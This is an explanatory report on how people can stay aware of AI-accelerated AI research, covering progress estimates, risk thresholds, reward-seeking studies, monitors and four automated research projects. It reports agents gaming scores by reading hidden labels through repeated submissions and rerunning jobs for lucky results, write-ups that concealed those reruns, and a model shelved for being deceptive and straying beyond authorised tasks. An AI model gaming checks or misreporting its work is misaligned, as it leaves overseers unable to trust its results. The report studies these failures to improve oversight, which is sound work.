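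As Brinsa points out, the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The last column below applies each estimate to the 12-month gap.

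| Analysis | Multiple of the old rate | Months to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Main analysis, low end | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Main analysis, best estimate | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Main analysis, high end | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The choice of analysis raises the longest estimate from 8 months to almost 11 but changes the shortest by only about a week. A lab that bases its safety plans on the shortest realistic time would therefore make much the same plans under either analysis.

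METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some team members disagreed, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The estimate that included all developers was lower. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

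### Will the faster rate last?

The cause of a speed-up affects how long it is likely to last. An improvement in training methods might raise the rate of progress once, while AI that helps with research could raise it again with each new model.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed heavily in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

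The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when labs started training models to reason at length. Agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. By April, three of the four measures examined showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models.

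A third possibility is a sudden gain from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier rate of progress. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit this pattern. The public scores cover too few models to show which explanation is right. The explanations also overlap, since METR itself thinks something other than AI helped to start the speed-up.

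If AI is the main cause, the faster rate may still be hard to sustain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently and had not seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power for training, which has not sped up, so Cotra estimates that better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. Doubling the pace with the same computing power then requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

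Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the help needed today is perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the match with Cotra's rough figure may be a coincidence.

Under this model, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled rate. Progress should slow down if the next AI model helps researchers no more than the current one, and speed up again if it helps much more. Supervisors who want to project beyond the next few months should therefore measure how much each new AI model helps with research, for example by giving the same task to teams with the old and the new one.

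*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but METR says the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

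Anthropic's forecasts would be especially useful for judging projection. METR's public estimate describes how fast the models have been improving, while the forecasts would show whether Anthropic predicted that pace. The company could publish each forecast once the model it concerns is a few months old, when the forecast would probably be less useful to competitors.

Outsiders' forecasts do not look accurate so far. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A lab with a 12-month gap that planned on 1.3 would have expected to cross the gap in a little over nine months. At METR's best estimate of the speed-up, the lab would have crossed it almost three months earlier.

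### Pretraining loss and Google DeepMind's steady trend

In November, OpenAI released a different measure of progress, the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

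The change greatly shortens warning time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68. Crossing that range would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one, so a lab that tests every three months could cross it entirely between tests.

But loss may not keep falling at the new rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research appeared at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March as the result of two years of research, which fits that timing. If gw is right, loss should soon fall more slowly again. The recent slope also depends on very few models, so the next two or three could change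 it a good deal.

The faster fall in loss is also not matched in two indexes based on models' test performance. METR's hypothesis, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), is that models may differ in how well they use many tokens, the pieces of text they write one at a time, to work through a task. A model could then improve a lot at predicting the next token without improving as much at long tasks.

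Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

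That explanation may be right, but the first model in a faster trend would also score above the old trend. Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report may have missed the start of a change, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about something the index does not measure. When two measures differ, a supervisor should plan around the one that shows faster progress until someone can explain the difference.

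### Can perplexity set a limit?

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity for decisions as well as forecasts. He proposes that they agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first need a better replacement for today's monitors of models' reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which comes after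 pretraining, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A lab could keep its loss just above the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

Comparing labs by their models' loss is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, although neither predicts the passage better. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem if both labs used the same text.

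Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also asks for other measurements. Loss is useful as an early sign because it is available before reinforcement learning and testing of the finished model, so if those stages take three months, a lab gains three months of warning. The warning is vague, though. Pachocki writes of the abilities he expects, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A safety officer could reasonably treat an unexpected fall in loss as a reason to prepare broader tests, but could not tell from it which safeguards to build.

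### Anthropic's warning thresholds

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell when research has reached a threshold, even with a lab's internal data.

In February, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low, based partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR reviewed the case and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no, as many as 17% of staff could have disagreed.

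METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This was a good objection, since acceleration became the main question within months. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because its own tests and the lack of public reports suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. It recommended larger surveys and more early evidence of progress.

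Anthropic's later safety policy, in force since July, sets two conditions for concluding that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, according to Cotra's summary. The company must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more computing power or other resources, is the cause.

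Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

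In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

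Anthropic's reasoning is defensible if the question is whether its best estimate had reached two, but for a warning it is more useful to ask how likely it was that the true figure was above two. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, that chance is about 46%. With the same standard error, a rule that triggered a warning at a 10% chance would have done so at an estimate of about 1.6.

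The tests that should have provided more certainty were becoming less informative. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure in general. Saturation is a particular problem for projection because scores stay near the maximum however fast later models improve. Labs therefore need harder tests ready before the old ones saturate.

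By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already met it. The public heard "not yet" in August and "imminently" in autumn, although by autumn progress had probably been about twice as fast for most of a year. Anthropic had some warning internally, but outsiders had very little.

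A threshold also helps only if the lab acts on it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) expects labs to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not. A lab's response would then depend on how its leaders feel about a model at the time, and a supervisor could not plan for that months ahead.

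### Did researchers foresee reward-seeking?

Supervisors can learn little about how a model will choose to behave from a forecast of its abilities. A reward-seeking model, for example, tends to do whatever it believes its grader will score highly, even when users or developers want something else. As a research agent, it might choose experiments that look impressive instead of ones that answer the question.

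Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to measure the tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026). Suppose a model starts using list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, after learning that graders prefer them. It might be aiming for a high score, or it might assume that users like them too. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers train the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer another. The model's choice then shows whose preferences it follows.

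They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The researchers foresaw that reward-seeking would grow, but they measured the increase only afterwards, when the model was already more than a year old. Other training runs may differ, especially those that include safety training.

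The method is still valuable for projection because a lab can apply it to copies of the model saved during training. If reward-seeking rises between the first two copies, supervisors can change the training before the model is finished. The method may also be harder for models to recognise than an ordinary honesty test, because they learn the invented preferences beforehand and the test tasks need not mention them.

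Other researchers are trying to predict such changes from theory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, for training that makes each kind of behaviour more common in proportion to its reward:

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

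Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model tries to guess what the grader will reward. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The covariance between guessing and reward is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the share of attempts that involve guessing rises by about three percentage points in one round, to 23%. If the two success rates stay the same, the share reaches 61% after ten rounds. The habit spreads because it tends to accompany success, even though nobody has deliberately rewarded it.

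The study first tested the idea on a toy model that chose from a fixed table of actions and was rewarded only for the quality of each action. Traits that tended to accompany good actions spread, those that accompanied bad actions declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. The study then turned to small language models. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not spread, however beneficial it might have been.

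A supervisor could use this to forecast habits as well as scores. If an early saved copy of the model sometimes flatters its grader, and those answers get more reward, the habit will probably grow. The forecast works only for traits that someone has thought to measure, and it can be wrong when success rates change during training. For example, flattering answers might stop getting more reward once the grader improves.

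In December, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader mathematical framework. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A model that practises on a thousand Python problems can learn a lot about Python. If it instead sees one problem from each of a thousand fields, it has less chance to learn any one field and more to gain from working out what graders reward.

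A lab can test this forecast by training two copies of a small model with equal computing power, one on a few environments and one on many, and then giving both the grader-or-user test. If the forecast holds, an executive who approves a broader training programme should expect more reward-seeking and pay for tests during the run.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

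The tests revealed the problem in time for executives to keep the model from the public. Projection should have helped earlier, when they could still have changed the training. No public account shows that OpenAI expected these traits before it tested the model. The company may have seen signs of them in saved copies and hoped that later training would remove them, but its decision to shelve the model so close to the planned release suggests that the extent of the problem surprised it.

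A dangerous model can also do harm before release if a lab's own researchers use it as an agent. Behaviour tests therefore need to be finished before internal use begins, which can be well before release. The next model may be harder to judge. Pachocki expects that as loss falls further, today's main methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will get better at recognising tests.

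Researchers foresaw the general tendency towards reward-seeking, but the public evidence suggests OpenAI found Astra's particular faults by testing. Labs could learn how far to trust their foresight by recording, before a training run, how often they expect the new model to deceive people or leave its authorised task. They could repeat the forecast at each checkpoint and publish the forecasts with the final test results.

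## What did supervisors know in published automated research projects?

Outsiders can rarely compare what supervisors knew during automated research with what the agents did. Four projects from 2026 allow a partial comparison, because the people who ran them published both the results and much about how the agents worked. None was designed to measure situation awareness, so the evidence has gaps.

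### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the project for general readers, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

The agents worked on an AI safety problem, which is that people may one day have to train models more capable than they are. Researchers can study this with existing models by training a larger model on labels from a smaller one, which makes many mistakes. The aim is for the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

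The agents tried to raise a single score, which the researchers measured on examples kept out of training:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the examples right, and the student would get 80% right with correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

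Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked more hours and were free to invent new methods. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours between them.

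People defined success by picking the problem, the two models, the data and the score. They also removed the correct labels from the agents' working environments and gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents decided which hypotheses to test, how to test them, what the results meant and what to try next.

Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. But in early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that required them to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. This is inconvenient for supervisors, because each step in such a sequence is a natural point to record a plan or ask a person to review it.

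### What the researchers could see

Wen and colleagues launched and monitored the agents from a dashboard. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded copies of their code to shared storage. The researchers kept the important logs outside the agents' working environments so an agent could not delete them by accident. Agents made every submission for scoring through a separate server, which could provide an independent check on coverage but would miss any experiment that an agent never submitted.

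They could also measure the overall direction of the work. Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the mix, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly across families. If nine agents each work in a different family, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six work in one family and three in another, it is 0.9 bits. A supervisor could use a drop like this to notice that the agents were converging, without reading every idea.

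The published accounts do not make clear whether anyone followed this measure during the project or only calculated it afterwards. They also leave out what the dashboard displayed, how often people looked at it, whether anyone stepped in, and how many experiments the agents ran. Each training run took less than two hours, so nine agents each doing one run at a time could have finished more than 400. The researchers may have followed these runs closely or mostly watched the best score rise.

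### Did they understand the winning methods?

The researchers understood the agents' methods well enough to explain several of them in a paragraph and a short outline of the code. One of the simpler methods, which recovered 68% of the gap, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. The researchers report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

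The agents made this easier by removing parts of a method to see which ones mattered. These tests are better evidence of why a method works than the agents' written explanations, and anyone can repeat them.

It is much less clear why the agents chose their experiments. The logs contain failed ideas and dead ends, which would make up a good part of a decision record. But the researchers do not trace any particular choice in their publications, or report testing whether the agents' stated reasons were the real ones.

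Readers can't be sure which method produced the headline result of 97%, because the best one that Wen and colleagues describe in detail recovered 93%. The two accounts also differ about which method the researchers later tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model. The version for general readers calls it the agents' most effective method, while the technical account identifies it as one that had recovered 78%. An executive who read only the general version would think that the best method had failed at scale, but the researchers may never have tried it at that scale.

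### Gaming and poor transfer

The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Wen and colleagues write that none of them predicted these tricks:

- In the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer.
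- In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Agents trained with many random starting points, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next one.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

The researchers had expected some gaming and, for example, balanced the coding data so that a problem's difficulty would not reveal the answer. They could probably have foreseen the label trick too, because entrants in machine learning competitions have long used repeated submissions to work out hidden answers, and these agents could submit without limit. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

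The researchers also used a common safeguard, a second set of test questions from different or harder sources, meant to expose methods that only suited the original data. Some of the shortcuts worked on those questions too. A supervisor cannot find such a problem from the scores and has to read the method. Reading it would show, for example, that the method always chooses the most common answer, which is obviously not a way of learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but does not say how it found them or how long that took.

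The researchers then tested two methods from the chat task on maths and coding. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The other recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried a method on Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they used a simple way of eliciting the model's judgements, so this single trial is weak evidence that the agents' ideas cannot work at scale.

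The coding result may have been a warning about the Sonnet 4 trial. The method that failed in the coding test relied on the student's judgements before training, which were poor for code. The method tried on Sonnet 4 also relied on the model's own judgements, which turned out to be too weak on the production data. Anthropic says the coding test came first, so a supervisor who knew why the method had failed there could have checked Sonnet 4's judgements before running the full trial. The published accounts include no forecast made before either test.

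### Autoresearch keeps whatever scores better

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an agent a much narrower job in March 2026. In his autoresearch system, the agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the earlier version and tries something else. The agent is not allowed to edit the file that contains the data and the test.

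At five minutes each, the agent can run about 100 experiments a night, according to Garry's List. A set of reader's notes, *karpathy/autoresearch*, compares the agent's instruction file to a brief for a graduate student. The software company Verdent quotes the file as telling the agent never to pause and ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep".

In one trial, according to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applying them together to a somewhat larger model sped up its training by 11%.

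Perception is easy in this system because every experiment lasts the same time, gets the same kind of score and ends with the agent keeping the change, discarding it or giving up after a crash. Karpathy could wake up and learn within a minute whether the model had improved overnight. He could also read the changes the agent had kept, which is easier because the agent is instructed to reject tiny gains that make the code ugly. But the loop runs equally well if nobody investigates why a change worked.

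A supervisor who follows only the score will also misread some failures. If a change slows learning for the first five minutes but speeds it up over the next five hours, the agent discards it, and in the record it looks like any other bad idea. The agent may also keep a useless change that scored well by luck.

Supervisors can reasonably ignore the reasons when a mistake wastes five minutes and someone later tests the winners on a larger model. Ignoring them would have been unwise in Anthropic's project, where a method could score well by avoiding the problem altogether.

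In a later contest, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number from 3,290 to 2,726, against a human record of 2,600. Someone who saw only the step counts would not have known that none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, or how the models' work differed. According to the company, the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

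### Two rejected papers

Much research has no single score to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

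David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed a paper on whether people can control a model's personality by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, since a model may pick up the words without changing much else. The agent also seemed to have hand-picked its five traits, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten.

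The other paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Nguyen knew from experience that those signals don't work, but also that their failure doesn't rule out others. The agent instead proposed a detector that Nguyen recognised as a version of published work. Nguyen also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the detector differently.

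The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. But their objections are specific enough for other experts to check. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems but listed them alongside minor ones, whereas Africa and Nguyen could tell which flaws undermined the papers. The agents responded to their AI reviewers mostly by adding caveats.

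Kirgis and colleagues also collected forecasts before the runs, which supervisors rarely do. Twelve of the coauthors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Seven of the eleven expected selective reporting, but a review of the logs found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results.

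The forecasters were therefore better at predicting poor research than at predicting how it would look from outside. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A supervisor watching for crashes would have thought the project was healthy at that point, but one who compared the time spent exploring with the plan would have noticed the problem with more than four days left.

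### Write-ups that overstated results

Epoch AI gave agents a similar test but compared their work with a method people had already invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of training a model. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

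The agents' write-ups made the research look better than it was. The transcripts show that both agents deliberately reran nearly identical training jobs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new techniques at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they were based on.

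A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method during its training. It scored highest by partly rebuilding that method without naming it. The researchers could tell because Astra had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

Africa and Nguyen found the main faults in the papers by drawing on months of work on the same questions. That expertise would not have been enough to catch Sol's reruns. The write-up contained no trace of them, so someone had to read the transcripts or count the training jobs. Epoch AI's reviewers also needed to know the existing methods to see that the agents had contributed little, and they had to check the training time to see that 35% was too generous.

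A supervisor therefore needs access to the record of the work and to someone who knows the subject, and the expert may be harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a thorough review took experts days. The agents did the research in only six days, so a lab running dozens of such projects at once will not have enough experts to review them all this carefully.

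### Awareness in the four projects

The table rates how well the public record documents what people knew in each project. They may have known more than they published.

| Project | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nine agents | Partly documented: the tools are described, but not how people used them | Partly documented: the methods are explained, but not the agents' choices | Partly documented: the researchers report being surprised, but publish no forecasts |
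| Autoresearch | Documented: every experiment has a score and an outcome | Partly documented: people can read the changes, but the system does not require reasons | Unknown |
| The two rejected papers | Documented: logs, spending and human interventions | Documented: expert reviews and an analysis of the logs, both after the runs | Documented: twelve forecasts from before the runs |
| Epoch AI's test | Partly documented: reviewers read transcripts afterwards, but what they followed live is unclear | Documented: reviewers worked out where the gains came from | Unknown |

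## Can AI summaries and AI monitors keep people aware?

Experts took days to review two AI-written papers carefully, and a lab's agents can produce far more than two in a week. Labs therefore use AI to read much of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher roon as saying that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what Astra produces. Supervisors then learn about the research second-hand, so their awareness depends on how good the AI's account is and how often they check it.

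### Summaries, alerts, answers and exceptions

AI monitors flag what people should see in agents' actions or reasoning. Labs can combine these monitors with several other arrangements. The examples here use the overnight experiments on worked proofs.

| Arrangement | What happens overnight | What the supervisor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated summary | An AI model condenses 40 runs into one page | Notice what is missing |
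| Alerts | A monitor flags the run with a sample of 20 instead of 2,000 | Judge whether it matters |
| Agents that answer questions | The researcher asks another agent which runs used the new scoring rule | Know what to ask |
| Management by exception | The agents carry on unless something goes outside set limits | Choose the right limits beforehand |

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes where this is going in "Steps of AI Adoption" (July 2026). At step 3, automatic reviews and controls on the agents' inputs act as guardrails, and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that people understand the work.

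Managing by exception may be the only way for one person to direct a thousand agents. But when the monitor raises no alert, either all is well or it has missed something. Suppose a serious problem occurs on one night in ten and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of problems, the chance that something is wrong on a night without an alert is about 1%. If it catches half, the chance is about 5%, and if it has stopped working, 10%. A supervisor who doesn't know what share of problems the monitor catches can't tell which figure applies.

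### The agent transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, set out what an agent should tell the person overseeing it. They based the model partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples are what an agent in the proofs project might report:

- Level 1, goals and actions: the agent is repeating the best mixture from 12 new random starting points.
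- Level 2, reasoning: the first result could have been luck, and the machines are free until nine.
- Level 3, expected outcomes and their uncertainty: the repeats should finish by noon, with a 40% chance of confirming a gain of at least one point.

A person's comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on both. The levels of an agent's report depend less on each other. Someone in a hurry, for example, may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning.

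The aim is calibrated trust, which means accepting the agent's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues stress that making an agent more transparent should not always increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, a good report should make people trust it less. They also expected fuller reports to add to workload, because there is more to read.

### What happened when people used such reports

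Fuller reports have mostly improved decisions, usually without adding workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments based on the model. In one, college students chose between plans that an agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. When they saw all three levels, they were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and they didn't take longer or report more workload. A follow-up found the same benefit, but people took longer to decide.

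Another experiment in the review measured awareness directly, by asking people about a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When the display included the robot's predictions, people understood its reasons better and were better at predicting what it would do next. Their knowledge of its basic state did not change. The effect was modest, and the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Van de Merwe's dissertation on ships avoiding collisions, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

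Adding detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robots, sometimes with a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and sometimes with the age of the information as well. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choices. When the age was added, they did about as badly as with no reason, perhaps because they found the age hard to interpret. They also trusted RoboLeader more in the two conditions where they did worse, so a lab shouldn't judge its AI summaries by how much staff trust them. When people had information about both routes from the start, the results depended more on how prone each person was to complacency.

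In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each made 200 choices with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would score 75%. Seeing how the adviser reached its advice made students more accurate and faster, and they reported less workload. Labeling the adviser "somewhat" or "highly" confident gave no overall benefit. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

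Earlier experiments cited in the same paper are less encouraging. In two, explanations helped people accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice. In a third, people who saw more of the automation's reasoning became worse at rejecting bad advice. That would be a serious weakness for a safety officer, whose job is largely to notice when a reassuring report is wrong.

These results support asking research agents for their reasons and forecasts, but the experiments were much simpler than supervising research. Students had at most 25 seconds for each choice in the 2024 study, and every choice had a right answer. The experimenters also designed the agents' reports, so people didn't have to judge whether a stated reason was the real one.

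### The automation conundrum

The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know the critical facts and be able to take over when it fails. Endsley (2023) calls this the automation conundrum in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*.

People have little reason to watch reliable automation, so they turn to other work. Its failures are rare and unexpected, and according to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events of this kind. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had great difficulty understanding or working with the automation.

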